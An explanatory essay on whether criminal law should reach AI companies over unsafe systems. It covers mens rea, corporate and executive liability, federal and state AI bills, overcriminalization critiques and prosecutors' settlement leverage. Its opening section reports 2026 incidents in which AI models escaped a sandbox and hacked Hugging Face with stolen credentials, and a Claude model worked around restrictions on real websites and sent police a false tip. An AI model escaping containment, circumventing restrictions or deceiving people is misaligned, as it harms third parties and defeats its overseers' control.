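# Overcriminalization and politicised prosecution in the criminal enforcement of AI safety

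## How criminal law can reach an AI company

Critics use the term "overcriminalization" for criminal law that has outgrown its purpose because it contains too many crimes, defines them too broadly, or punishes people who do not deserve to be treated as criminals. Both the left and the right in American politics have made this complaint for decades. It now bears on artificial intelligence because some officials and advocates want prosecutors to charge AI companies or their executives over unsafe systems. Opponents object that American law already has too many crimes, and that vague safety offences would let governments pressure firms they dislike. Supporters reply that fines are an operating cost for companies this rich, and that nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing an AI system might do.

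Two sets of incidents made prosecution a practical question in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. OpenAI had told the models to chain software flaws into a working cyberattack. According to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, they reached the open internet and used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to get what they needed. Within days two members of Congress had a bill ready, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), and Florida was already investigating OpenAI. Then on October 9 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its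 model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune covered, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. A person who did such things on purpose could face criminal charges, but here software did them, and criminal law is hard to apply to harm that nobody intended.

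### Crimes and civil violations

When a company breaks a civil rule, the government can sue it for a penalty and need only show that the violation more likely than not occurred. To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and for any serious charge the defendant can insist on a jury. Unlike a civil judgment, a conviction leaves a criminal record and can lead to prison for a person or the loss of government contracts for a company.

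The size of a payment does not reliably show whether it is a criminal fine or a civil penalty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of the most capable AI models, would set the criminal fine for defying an emergency order at up to $1 million per violation. The civil penalty for the same conduct could reach $10 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. A company with billions in revenue would worry more about the civil penalty, but the crime would also carry up to ten years in prison, which would worry its chief executive more.

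### The ladder of mental states

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. American lawyers usually follow the ranking of these mental states in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners.

Purpose, the most culpable mental state, means that the defendant wants the result, like an engineer who points a model at a competitor's servers to steal its data. Knowledge, one step down, means that the defendant may not care about the result but is practically certain that it will follow, like a sales manager who sells unrestricted access to a customer she knows to be a ransomware gang.

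Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose executives read a test report in which a model repeatedly escapes its sandbox, and they connect it to the internet anyway to meet a launch date. They neither want a break-in nor are sure that one will happen, but they saw the risk and took it. A negligent defendant did not see the risk but should have. A company may be negligent if it skips a containment test that all its competitors run and so never learns that its model can escape. The Code requires a gross departure from acceptable conduct for both recklessness and negligence, so criminal negligence is much worse than the carelessness that loses an ordinary civil lawsuit.

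Strict liability offences are at the bottom of the ladder and require no guilty mental state for at least one of their elements. If a statute made it a crime to report a safety incident more than 72 hours after discovery, and required nothing else, a company that filed at hour 73 because of a power cut would be guilty. Legislatures mostly keep such offences for minor regulatory matters. Where a federal criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, courts ordinarily presume that Congress meant to require some guilty knowledge. Federal statutes also use the term "willfully", which is not on the Code's ladder and in most criminal statutes means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

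The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters a great deal for AI developers, and it can put those that test thoroughly at a legal disadvantage. Thorough testing reveals dangers that make a later release reckless, while a developer that tests very little can plead that it did not know about them. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, but the doctrine applies only to people who already suspect the truth and take steps to avoid confirming it.

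### How companies and executives become liable

Prosecutors can charge an AI company, but not the AI system itself. American law treats the system as property, with no rights or duties of its own, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*. The Supreme Court settled in 1909 that a company can be convicted of a crime, when it upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad, whose traffic managers had arranged illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Under the rule that federal courts took from the case, called respondeat superior, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and means, at least in part, to benefit the company.

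In US federal courts, a company can be convicted of a crime even if nobody senior knew about it. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels although the purchasing agent responsible had acted against company policy and direct instructions. Some courts have also let juries add together what different employees knew, which could matter at an AI company where one team holds the alarming test results and another team ships the product. Other jurisdictions require prosecutors to prove more. Under the Model Penal Code's rule for most serious crimes, the board or a high-ranking manager must have authorised the offence or recklessly tolerated it.

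Even the broad federal rule requires a guilty human, and the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to find one. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, but a model is not an employee, and courts base a company's guilt on the acts and thoughts of people. The staff who ran the test intended the models to mount an attack inside the sandbox. Unless someone also intended them to get out and attack a real company, the statute fits the case poorly.

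Mukherjee and Chang want to narrow this gap by treating a system's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it. In their scheme, a system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The idea looks most useful for recklessness and negligence, since a jury can treat missing safeguards as some evidence of the risks that developers accepted. It is much less useful for crimes of intent, because a model's pursuit of a goal is weak evidence that any employee shared it.

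Executives are in principle liable only for what they themselves do or help others to do. The exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which grew out of two Supreme Court cases on food and drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. It did so without proof that he knew of the shipments, because he had a responsible share in the business that produced them. *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same reasoning to the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Court held that an officer is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly,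 and he failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation is not guilty.

Park was fined $250, but the doctrine can also lead to jail. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives whose eggs had spread salmonella. The doctrine applies only where a statute makes the underlying violation a crime without requiring a guilty mind. The leading example is the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which today covers executives whose AI products count as medical devices. No AI statute or bill in the table below creates such a crime for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so a prosecutor would need a new law to bring a *Park* case over a frontier model.

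### General crimes applied to AI

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general-purpose statutes govern it. A prosecutor who wants to charge an AI company today therefore starts with criminal laws that apply to everyone.

Criminal law can reach an AI company through the hacking statute or through aiding and abetting, which makes a helper guilty of the main crime if the helper intends to bring it about. A company that sells the same chatbot to millions of people will rarely have that intent when one of them commits a crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case that drew on the criminal-law principles, the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used their generally available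 services. A company would be more likely to meet the test if its staff knew what a particular customer was planning and gave that customer special help.

Fraud and false-statement laws are easier to apply to a company, because the criminal act is something a person said. An executive who tells investors that a model passed safety tests it failed may be committing wire fraud if the lie is material and part of a scheme to get their money. A separate federal statute sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and willfully lying to a federal agency about a material matter.

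A purely civil disclosure law still increases criminal exposure, though only for people who lie. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains only civil penalties, but it would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. An employee who knowingly lied in such a report could go to prison under the general false-statements statute.

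The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also leave general crimes in place. It would stop states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers in frontier-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but states could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Most of a state's ordinary criminal code consists of such laws.

### Offences written for AI

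Frontier AI statutes rely almost entirely on civil penalties. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Only the state Attorney General may sue under the law's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). SB 53 punishes false statements only with a civil penalty, whereas a draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have widened the crime of perjury, according to LegiPlex.

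New York's RAISE Act penalises many of the same failures, and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat offenders. Another section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), adds a small daily penalty for companies that fail to register or to correct false information. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

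By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage if they had published a safety protocol and transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so negligence alone would not remove the protection. Illinois lawmakers have since passed a different bill, SB 315, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

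| Measure | Maximum penalties | Mental state | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Civil: $1 million per violation | None stated; statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt from the ban on false statements | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Civil: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures | None stated in the penalty sections | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
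| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Civil: $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order. Criminal: $1 million fine and 10 years in prison | Willfulness for the crime; knowledge for false transparency reports; otherwise none stated | Bill, introduced July 23, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Civil: $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions | None; culpability and good faith affect only the amount | Bill, introduced July 23, 2026 |
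| Illinois SB 3444 | None; it limits liability | Protection ends if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly | Bill, introduced February 4, 2026 |

Neither federal bill had got far by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a referral to two House committees on the day of introduction and nothing after it. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced the same day, competes with dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

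The table contains only one crime, and it is narrower than the debate might suggest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses that phrase for a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It would be a crime to willfully violate the order, or to willfully direct, induce or procure a violation. Releasing a dangerous model would not in itself be an offence under the bill. Because the order must name the model, describe the restrictions and set a timeline, a company that receives one should know what it has to do.

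The Secretary has room for judgment one step earlier, in deciding whether to issue the order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full written finding, and that order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for an expedited hearing, but no court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company that thought the Secretary's facts were wrong would have to comply in the meantime, and an executive who told staff to ignore the order would risk prison before any judge had examined those facts.

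### Selective, vindictive and unpopular prosecutions

Prosecutors choose whom to investigate, what to charge and what to drop. Most complaints about politicised enforcement are about how they use this power, known as prosecutorial discretion. Public debate tends to conflate different kinds of complaint.

In law, a prosecution is selective when the prosecutor charges one party for an improper reason and leaves similar parties alone. For example, two AI companies might file equally false incident reports, and the government might charge only the one whose founder criticised the president. A prosecution is vindictive when it punishes someone for exercising a legal right, as when a company challenges an emergency order in court and a week later the prosecutor adds felony counts to what had been a minor case. Either kind can be unlawful even if the defendant is guilty.

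Many prosecutions are unpopular without being selective. The evidence is good and the prosecutor would charge any comparable firm, but the industry, or half the country, thinks the case is political. Whether a charge is selective depends on how the government treats others in the same position, not on public opinion or on whether the prosecutor dislikes the defendant and enjoys the publicity. That comparison is hard to make for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train such models and no two of the incidents in 2026 were quite alike.

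## The objection that there are already too many crimes

Much of the opposition to new AI offences rests on a complaint about overcriminalization that lawyers were making long before frontier AI models existed. Someone who shares that complaint can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose creating a new crime to deal with it.

### What the critics object to

Critics of overcriminalization often start with the silliest laws, though repealing them would change very little. *The Overcriminalization Phenomenon* (Luna, 2005) lists dozens of them. Delaware made it a crime to sell perfume as a beverage, Massachusetts punished people who frightened pigeons from their nests, and Salt Lake City could jail a resident for failing to return library books.

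Luna's real target is wider. He defines overcriminalization as creating crimes or imposing sentences without justification, and he counts six forms of it:

- offences that nothing can justify
- offences that duplicate existing ones
- doctrines that stretch guilt to people who are barely to blame
- federal crimes that lie outside Congress's constitutional powers
- punishments far out of proportion to the wrong
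- heavy-handed enforcement of petty violations, often as a pretext for something else

His example of duplication is the federal crime of carjacking, since robbery and kidnapping were already crimes. He illustrates stretched guilt with the case of Edward Hanousek, a construction supervisor who got six months in prison under the Clean Water Act because a worker accidentally ruptured an oil pipeline with a backhoe. Hanousek was off duty and at home. The appeals court held that ordinary negligence, the kind that makes someone liable in a civil lawsuit, was enough to convict him. An AI executive might well worry about that case, because the person in charge was convicted over an accident that someone else caused.

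Harvey Silverglate, a Boston civil liberties lawyer, makes the boldest version of the complaint in *Three Felonies A Day* (2011). He argues that federal crimes have become so numerous, broad and vague that an ordinary professional probably commits several a day without knowing it. The number in the title seems to be rhetorical. A reader at Econlib, who called the book excellent, searched it for support for the figure and found none.

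Silverglate's cases are better evidence than his title, but they also need some care. In *The Problem of Vague Laws*, Schneier picks out one involving new technology, the prosecution of Bradford Councilman, who worked at a company that listed books online and provided email to book dealers. In 2001 prosecutors charged him under the federal wiretap laws because the company had copied emails on their way to the dealers. Silverglate treats the copying as ordinary behaviour for an internet provider, prosecuted under a statute that Congress wrote before the internet existed. Prosecutors alleged that Councilman had staff copy and read messages from Amazon to gain a commercial advantage. Judges disagreed for years about whether the statute covered email in temporary storage, and a jury eventually acquitted him. The statute fit the new technology badly, but whether Councilman was an innocent man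 caught by a vague law depends on whose account of the facts one accepts.

### Why legislatures keep adding crimes

Stuntz's *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) offers the best-known explanation of how criminal codes grew so large, and *De-Democratizing Criminal Law* (2020) ranks it among the most heavily cited articles in the field. Stuntz looked at what legislators, prosecutors and judges each stand to gain. He thought the usual explanation, that voters reward politicians who are tough on crime, left too much out, because criminal codes had kept growing even when the public was not especially punitive.

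A legislator who votes for a broad new crime gets credit immediately and almost no blame if the crime also covers harmless conduct. Prosecutors choose the defendants, so they take the blame if they charge somebody sympathetic. Legislators can therefore define an offence much more broadly than the conduct they want to punish and trust prosecutors not to charge the rest.

Broad and overlapping offences help prosecutors by making convictions easier to obtain. If one offence has an element that is hard to prove, a prosecutor can charge another offence without it. Stuntz discussed *Brogan v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court upheld a union officer's conviction for answering "no" when federal investigators asked whether he had taken bribes. Proving bribery takes financial records and cooperative witnesses, whereas proving the false denial mostly takes testimony from the agents who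 heard it. A prosecutor who can add charges like this one can also offer to drop them in return for a guilty plea.

Judges have more reason than legislators or prosecutors to prefer narrow crimes, but in Stuntz's account they have the least influence. Most defendants plead guilty, so judges seldom have to decide what a statute covers. When they read one narrowly, the legislature can amend it to restore the broader reading. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the mail fraud statute protected only money and property, and Congress restored a wider reading the following year. The Constitution doesn't help judges much either, since it regulates searches and trials closely but places few limits on what a legislature may make a crime.

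A criminal code now serves as a list of options for prosecutors rather than a guide to what will get people punished. Stuntz calls prosecutors the system's "real lawmakers", and he proposed giving judges more constitutional power over the content of criminal law.

Some of Stuntz's account looks weaker now than it did in 2001. Darryl Brown pointed out in *Democracy and Decriminalization* (2007) that state legislatures also repeal offences, cut penalties and reject many crime bills. This is evidence against a view that *Rethinking Overcriminalization* reports as a near-consensus among scholars, that criminal law is a "one-way ratchet" which expands and never contracts because few people lobby against new crimes. Since 2010 the Supreme Court has also repeatedly narrowed the federal fraud and corruption statutes, and Congress has mostly let those rulings stand. Stuntz's account of what legislators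 and prosecutors want still seems right to many scholars, but the expansion of criminal law is less automatic than he made it sound.

### What a legislature may make a crime

Stuntz explains why there are too many crimes but gives no test for deciding which ones should go. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of law, proposed one in his book *Overcriminalization* (2008). Husak objects to both the number of crimes and how much conduct they cover between them. Gardner explains in a review of the book that a legislature could reduce the number by making each crime broader, which would be no improvement. In AI, a single offence of "releasing an unsafe model" would add only one crime but could cover nearly every decision a developer makes.

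Husak proposes seven constraints. He thinks that existing criminal law already presupposes four of them:

- A crime must aim at a nontrivial harm or evil.
- The conduct must be wrongful.
- The offender must deserve punishment.
- The burden of justifying a crime lies with those who want it.

Husak argues for the other three independently, and borrows them from the way American courts review some laws that burden constitutional rights. The state must have a substantial interest, the law must directly advance that interest, and the law must reach no further than necessary. Courts usually ask only whether a criminal law has some rational basis, and he thinks this test is too lenient for a law that can put people in prison.

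Gardner admires the book but doubts that the four internal constraints would stop legislators from creating new crimes. Every legislator who proposes a crime believes that it addresses a real harm. And if a law is morally acceptable, breaking it is usually wrong, so we cannot use the wrongfulness constraint to judge whether the law was acceptable. He raises a similar objection to the constraint about desert. He thinks legislators neglect the important question, which is whether the law actually prevents the harm, in proportion to the burdens it imposes. They tend to assume that banning something reduces it, but a ban may only drive it underground, where it is harder to supervise.

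I think Gardner's question matters more for AI than any of the four constraints he criticises.

A developer that fears prosecution might test more carefully, or it might test less and write less down. Nobody has good evidence yet about which effect would be larger.

Husak sets extra requirements for crimes that punish people for creating a risk, which is the form most AI safety offences would take. The risk must be substantial, and the ban must reduce it. The feared harm must be one that the state could punish someone for causing deliberately. The offender must also be culpable with respect to that harm, not merely for breaking a rule. An offence aimed at models that could help kill thousands of people would easily meet the requirement about the type of harm, but people in the field disagree about whether the risk is substantial. A strict liability version would fail the culpability requirement.

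*Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* finds that new British terrorism and money-laundering offences pass Husak's tests if they are seen as protecting people who are vulnerable to crime. On that reading, his theory may legitimise many of the laws he wanted to limit. A well-drafted AI offence could probably pass in the same way, since its supporters would describe the whole public as vulnerable.

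### What the counts measure

Nobody knows how many federal crimes there are. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Perils of Overcriminalization*, neither the Justice Department nor the American Bar Association has managed to count them. In 2010 the head of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) put the number of criminal statutes at over 4,450, with tens of thousands more offences in regulations (NACDL, *Without Intent*, 2010).

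The most systematic attempt to count federal crimes is *Count the Code* (2022), by Heritage and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Its researchers wrote software to search the US Code for language that creates crimes. They found 1,510 sections in the 2019 Code that created at least one crime, up from 1,111 in 1994, and estimated that the 1,510 sections contained 5,199 crimes. Others can repeat the method, but its results depend on how statutes are worded, and it leaves out regulations.

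Heritage, a conservative think tank, and the defence lawyers' association also tried to measure the quality of new offences. They graded the mental state required by each of 446 non-violent, non-drug offences that members of Congress proposed in 2005 and 2006. According to the foreword to the Heritage Foundation's *Without Intent Revisited*, 57 percent lacked an adequate mental-state requirement. The two groups repeated the exercise for the Congress of 2015 and 2016 and concluded that more progress was needed.

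The 57 percent figure describes proposals, most of which never became law, and the groups that graded them were campaigning for stricter requirements. Courts also often read a mental state into a statute that omits one, so a badly drafted offence may be less harsh in practice than on paper. The study is good evidence that members of Congress draft crimes carelessly, but much weaker evidence of how many blameless people go to prison.

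In *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law* (2012), Susan Klein and Ingrid Grobey compared the growth of the federal code with what federal prosecutors did, and found that the new statutes had made little difference to the caseload. Adding a crime to the code doesn't increase the prison population if nobody is charged with it. Federal prosecutors bring only a small share of the country's felony cases, and most of those concern immigration, drugs, guns and fraud.

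The Heritage Foundation's *The Extent of America’s Overcriminalization Problem* answers that society should correct such errors, especially when there are few of them, because people can no longer rely on clemency to fix them and should not have to. That is fair, but it abandons the claim that the problem is enormous. Stuntz gives critics a better reply, which is that an offence prosecutors rarely charge can still help them obtain a guilty plea to another offence, an effect that conviction statistics would miss. Husak himself later asked, in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, whether the problem lies in the law on the books or in the law in action, and urged reformers to settle such questions before repealing laws.

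### Mens rea reform and the 2025 executive order

Most of these critics support a stricter rule on mental states. NACDL wants no one convicted unless they intentionally did something inherently wrongful, or something they knew was unlawful. Read strictly, this rule would eliminate many crimes of recklessness and negligence, including forms of manslaughter that few people want to abolish. It would also protect an AI executive who knowingly took a grave risk but broke no specific rule.

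In 2015 members of Congress introduced bills to set a default mental state requirement for federal crimes whose statutes specified none. In a news release, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) defended reform as critical for "the little guy who cannot afford cadres of high priced lawyers". The Justice Department and many Democrats saw the legislation as a gift to large companies, and the bills did not pass.

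Benjamin Levin examined this dispute in *Mens Rea Reform and Its Discontents* (2019). He took seriously the worry that stricter mens rea rules would mainly help corporate and white-collar defendants, since the typical defendant in a drug or robbery case would gain little. But he was also wary of progressives who want a smaller criminal system except for defendants they dislike. Both points apply to AI companies, which are powerful corporate defendants.

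On May 9, 2025, President Trump gave the reformers part of what they wanted by signing an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. It discourages criminal enforcement of regulations, and disfavours strict liability offences in particular. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what the rules require and choose to break them, causing or risking substantial public harm. Agencies had a year to publish lists of the regulations they enforce through criminal penalties, with the mental state required for each. When they propose a new rule that carries criminal penalties, they are supposed to specify the required mental state in the notice.

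Agencies also had to explain how they decide which cases to refer to the Justice Department. Several did so in the summer of 2025, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Labor. Their policies largely repeat the factors in the order, which include the harm done or risked, the defendant's potential gain, and whether the defendant had specialised knowledge or expertise. The last factor would favour referring a frontier developer, since few companies know more about the dangers of their own product.

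The order is a weak protection. It cannot repeal a crime that Congress created, it does not bind the states, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It also exempts the enforcement of laws related to national security, and a government might well classify an AI safety rule that way.

### How far the objection carries to AI

Frontier AI legislation has so far added little to the number of crimes. Of the five measures compared in the previous section, only the FRONTIER Act contains a new crime, and that crime requires willfulness, which would satisfy most critics of weak mental-state requirements.

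Luna's account of the politics suggests why. He says legislators can ignore the opponents of new crimes, mostly defence lawyers and civil liberties groups, with almost no political risk. AI companies are harder to ignore because they employ lobbyists and threaten to take their business elsewhere. A disaster with many deaths could change this quickly. Until then, the theory that legislatures criminalise whatever they can does not describe AI policy very well.

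The argument about fair warning also applies poorly to frontier AI developers. The typical victim Silverglate describes is a professional who does not know that a law exists. A frontier developer has lawyers who read each bill as it is introduced and often comment on the draft. There are only a handful of such companies, so a regulator could contact each one directly.

Critics have a partial answer, because broad laws may not stay confined to the largest companies. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argues that if developers are liable for what others do with a general-purpose tool, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to build one. The worry is reasonable, but the article's example is poor. Reason objects that under a California bill, SB 1047, a developer could face criminal penalties because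 others misused its model. The criminal penalties in that draft were for perjury, so a developer would be punished for its own lies. Legislators can also address Howard's worry by exempting small developers, as California did in SB 53 when it reserved the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

The objection is harder to answer for employees. A company's lawyers represent the company, and an engineer who signs off on a safety test may have no one to advise her about her own legal exposure. She also has much less money than the company to fight a charge. If an AI offence applied to anyone who "contributes to" an unsafe release, the familiar complaint about ordinary professionals would apply to her almost unchanged.

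The objection about blame applies much more strongly to frontier developers than the one about warning, because having money and good advice does not make a person blameworthy. In a case like Hanousek's, a jury can ask what a careful supervisor would have done, because builders have worked near pipelines for a long time. Frontier developers have only a few years of practice, and they disagree about which tests to run and what results should stop a release. A jury in a negligence case would have to settle those questions after an accident, when every missed warning looks obvious. Recklessness is easier to defend as a basis for punishment, because the prosecutor must show that the defendant was aware of the risk. Strict liability is the hardest to defend, because a developer could take every precaution known at the time and still be convicted when its model behaved in a new way.

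Another complaint, made by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that tens of thousands of federal regulations now carry criminal penalties. The FRONTIER Act's crime is not much like these, because the developer would receive an order addressed to it by name. The complaint would have more force if Congress let an agency write general safety rules and made it a crime to break them. The agency would need to revise the rules often to keep up with the technology, and each revision would change what counts as a crime without a vote in Congress. That is tolerable when the penalty is a fine but harder to accept when it is prison, unless the offence is limited to people who knew about the rule and broke it anyway.

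Some critics also argue that existing law is enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers to treat AI systems as innocent until there is evidence of harm, and Reason adds that product liability and other existing laws already cover most of what people will do with AI. This is largely right about lies. An executive who deceives investors or a federal agency about a safety test can already go to prison. A special crime of lying about AI safety would overlap with existing crimes, as carjacking statutes do, and would mostly give prosecutors one more charge to bargain with.

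The claim that existing law already covers the harm is much less convincing when a model causes it on its own. The hacking statute, for example, fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. A new offence of recklessly releasing or connecting a dangerous system would therefore cover conduct that current law may miss, so critics cannot dismiss it as a duplicate. They would have to argue that the conduct does not deserve punishment, or that civil penalties would deter it just as well.

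The traditional objection is strongest against AI crimes that apply to the general public. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited free speech in opposing a House bill with criminal penalties for some unlabelled deepfakes. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison under export-control law. Commentators noticed that it might apply to people who downloaded DeepSeek, a popular Chinese model. Those penalties require a willful violation, so an unwitting user should have had a defence. But millions of people had downloaded the model, few of them had a lawyer, and prosecutors would have had to decide which of them to charge.

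## The objection that vague crimes give governments leverage

A prosecutor can use a broad crime to put pressure on a company without ever convicting it. If an indictment would ruin the company, its directors may accept almost any terms to avoid one, including terms that no judge could have imposed after a trial. This leverage worries even people who don't object to the number of existing crimes, because one vague AI offence would be enough to create it.

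Robert Jackson gave the best-known warning about prosecutors' power in *The Federal Prosecutor* (Jackson, 1940), a speech he made as Attorney General to the US attorneys, who run federal prosecutions in their districts. He said that a prosecutor has more "control over life, liberty, and reputation" than anyone else in the country. Much of the damage he described comes before a trial. A prosecutor can announce an investigation publicly or send agents to interview a person's friends. A prosecutor can also obtain an indictment by giving a grand jury one side of the story, then drop the case before the defence can answer.

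Jackson thought prosecutors had to choose their cases, because the Justice Department would have needed more than ten times its staff to pursue every probable violation. He wanted them to choose the cases with the most flagrant conduct, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof. He feared that they would instead pick a person and then search the law books for an offence. With so many crimes to choose from, they could probably find at least a technical violation by almost anyone.

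He was especially worried about "subversive activities" because prosecutors lacked the kind of definite standard they had for murder or larceny. A crime of releasing an "unsafe" AI model could create a similar problem. An official who disliked one company could, perhaps sincerely, call its model unsafe and a rival's acceptable.

The comparison is imperfect because Jackson was defending people with unpopular opinions, whereas releasing a dangerous model is an act. He wanted prosecutors to pursue every overt act that broke the laws protecting the nation. But he relied mainly on the prosecutor's own sense of fair play to prevent abuse, which would do little to reassure a company that doubts the prosecutor is fair. The Jackson List's *the federal prosecutor in 1940 and in hope even today* (2026), which reprints the speech, accuses the department's current leaders of acting from "political, personalized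 animus".

### From an inquiry to a settlement

FBI agents can open a preliminary investigation on any allegation or information that points to a possible crime. Prosecutors can then subpoena documents through a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to issue an indictment. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company that objects to the subpoena as irrelevant must show that there is no reasonable possibility that the documents bear on the general subject of the investigation.

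How much evidence a prosecutor can ask for depends largely on how broad the offence is. If the crime is defying a written order to suspend a model, the relevant documents are the order and any records of how the company responded. But if the crime is failing to take reasonable care in developing AI, almost everything is relevant, including years of test results, safety budgets, board minutes and engineers' private messages about whether a launch was rushed.

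Answering such demands is expensive even for a company that is never charged. Walmart spent more than $900 million on investigations and compliance during a US inquiry into foreign bribery, about three times the $282 million it paid to settle in 2019. Some of that spending bought better controls.

A grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It usually hears only from the prosecutor, who has no constitutional duty to present evidence that favours the company. Once indicted, a company has few ways to end the case early. A defendant in a civil lawsuit can ask the judge to rule before trial that the other side's evidence is too weak, but federal criminal procedure has no equivalent. The company can ask the judge to dismiss the charge because the alleged facts would not be a crime even if they were true, but that argument is weaker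 under a vague statute, because almost any set of facts might qualify as a crime.

Federal purchasing rules let agencies suspend a contractor from new contracts as soon as a grand jury indicts it for fraud or certain other offences. Lenders may also raise their rates or refuse to lend after an indictment, which could hurt an AI developer that depends on outside money to build data centres. A hospital or bank that uses the developer's model may wait for the verdict or switch to a competitor.

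A prosecutor who offers a settlement at this stage offers relief from all of these consequences as well as from the charge. The extra charges that Stuntz described as bargaining chips make the offer more attractive. A company that knows it is under investigation may also make concessions outside any settlement, such as quietly postponing a release or no longer criticising an official. A public threat might have the same effect before any inquiry opens, which is one reason President Trump's threat of criminal consequences against Anthropic in 2026 alarmed critics.

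### How a weak case can produce a large settlement

The following figures are invented. Suppose an indictment alone would cost an AI company $3 billion in lost contracts and finance, even if a jury acquitted it. Suppose also that the prosecutor has a 10% chance of winning a conviction, which would carry a $500 million fine.

The expected fine is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million. If the fine were the company's only risk, it should pay no more than $50 million to settle. But settling also avoids the $3 billion cost of the indictment, so the company gains from any settlement below $3.05 billion. In general, the most it should pay is *C* + *pF*, where *C* is the cost of the indictment, *p* is the chance of conviction and *F* is the fine.

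The strength of the evidence hardly affects this limit. If the chance of conviction doubled to 20%, the limit would rise only from $3.05 billion to $3.1 billion. Even if the company were certain to be acquitted, it would gain from any settlement below $3 billion.

Now suppose the indictment would cost only $100 million. The limit falls to $150 million, and the strength of the evidence matters much more, because doubling the chance of conviction would raise the limit by a third, to $200 million. A company in this position can afford to fight a weak case.

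These limits are the most a company would rationally pay, and it may settle for less. They also assume that the prosecutor will indict if the company refuses to settle, but a prosecutor with a 10% chance of winning may well be bluffing. Losing a famous trial is embarrassing, and under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring a case only if they expect the evidence to be enough for a conviction. If the company in the $3 billion example thought the prosecutor was only 20% likely to indict, its limit would fall from $3.05 billion to $610 million, which is still more than the largest fine it could receive.

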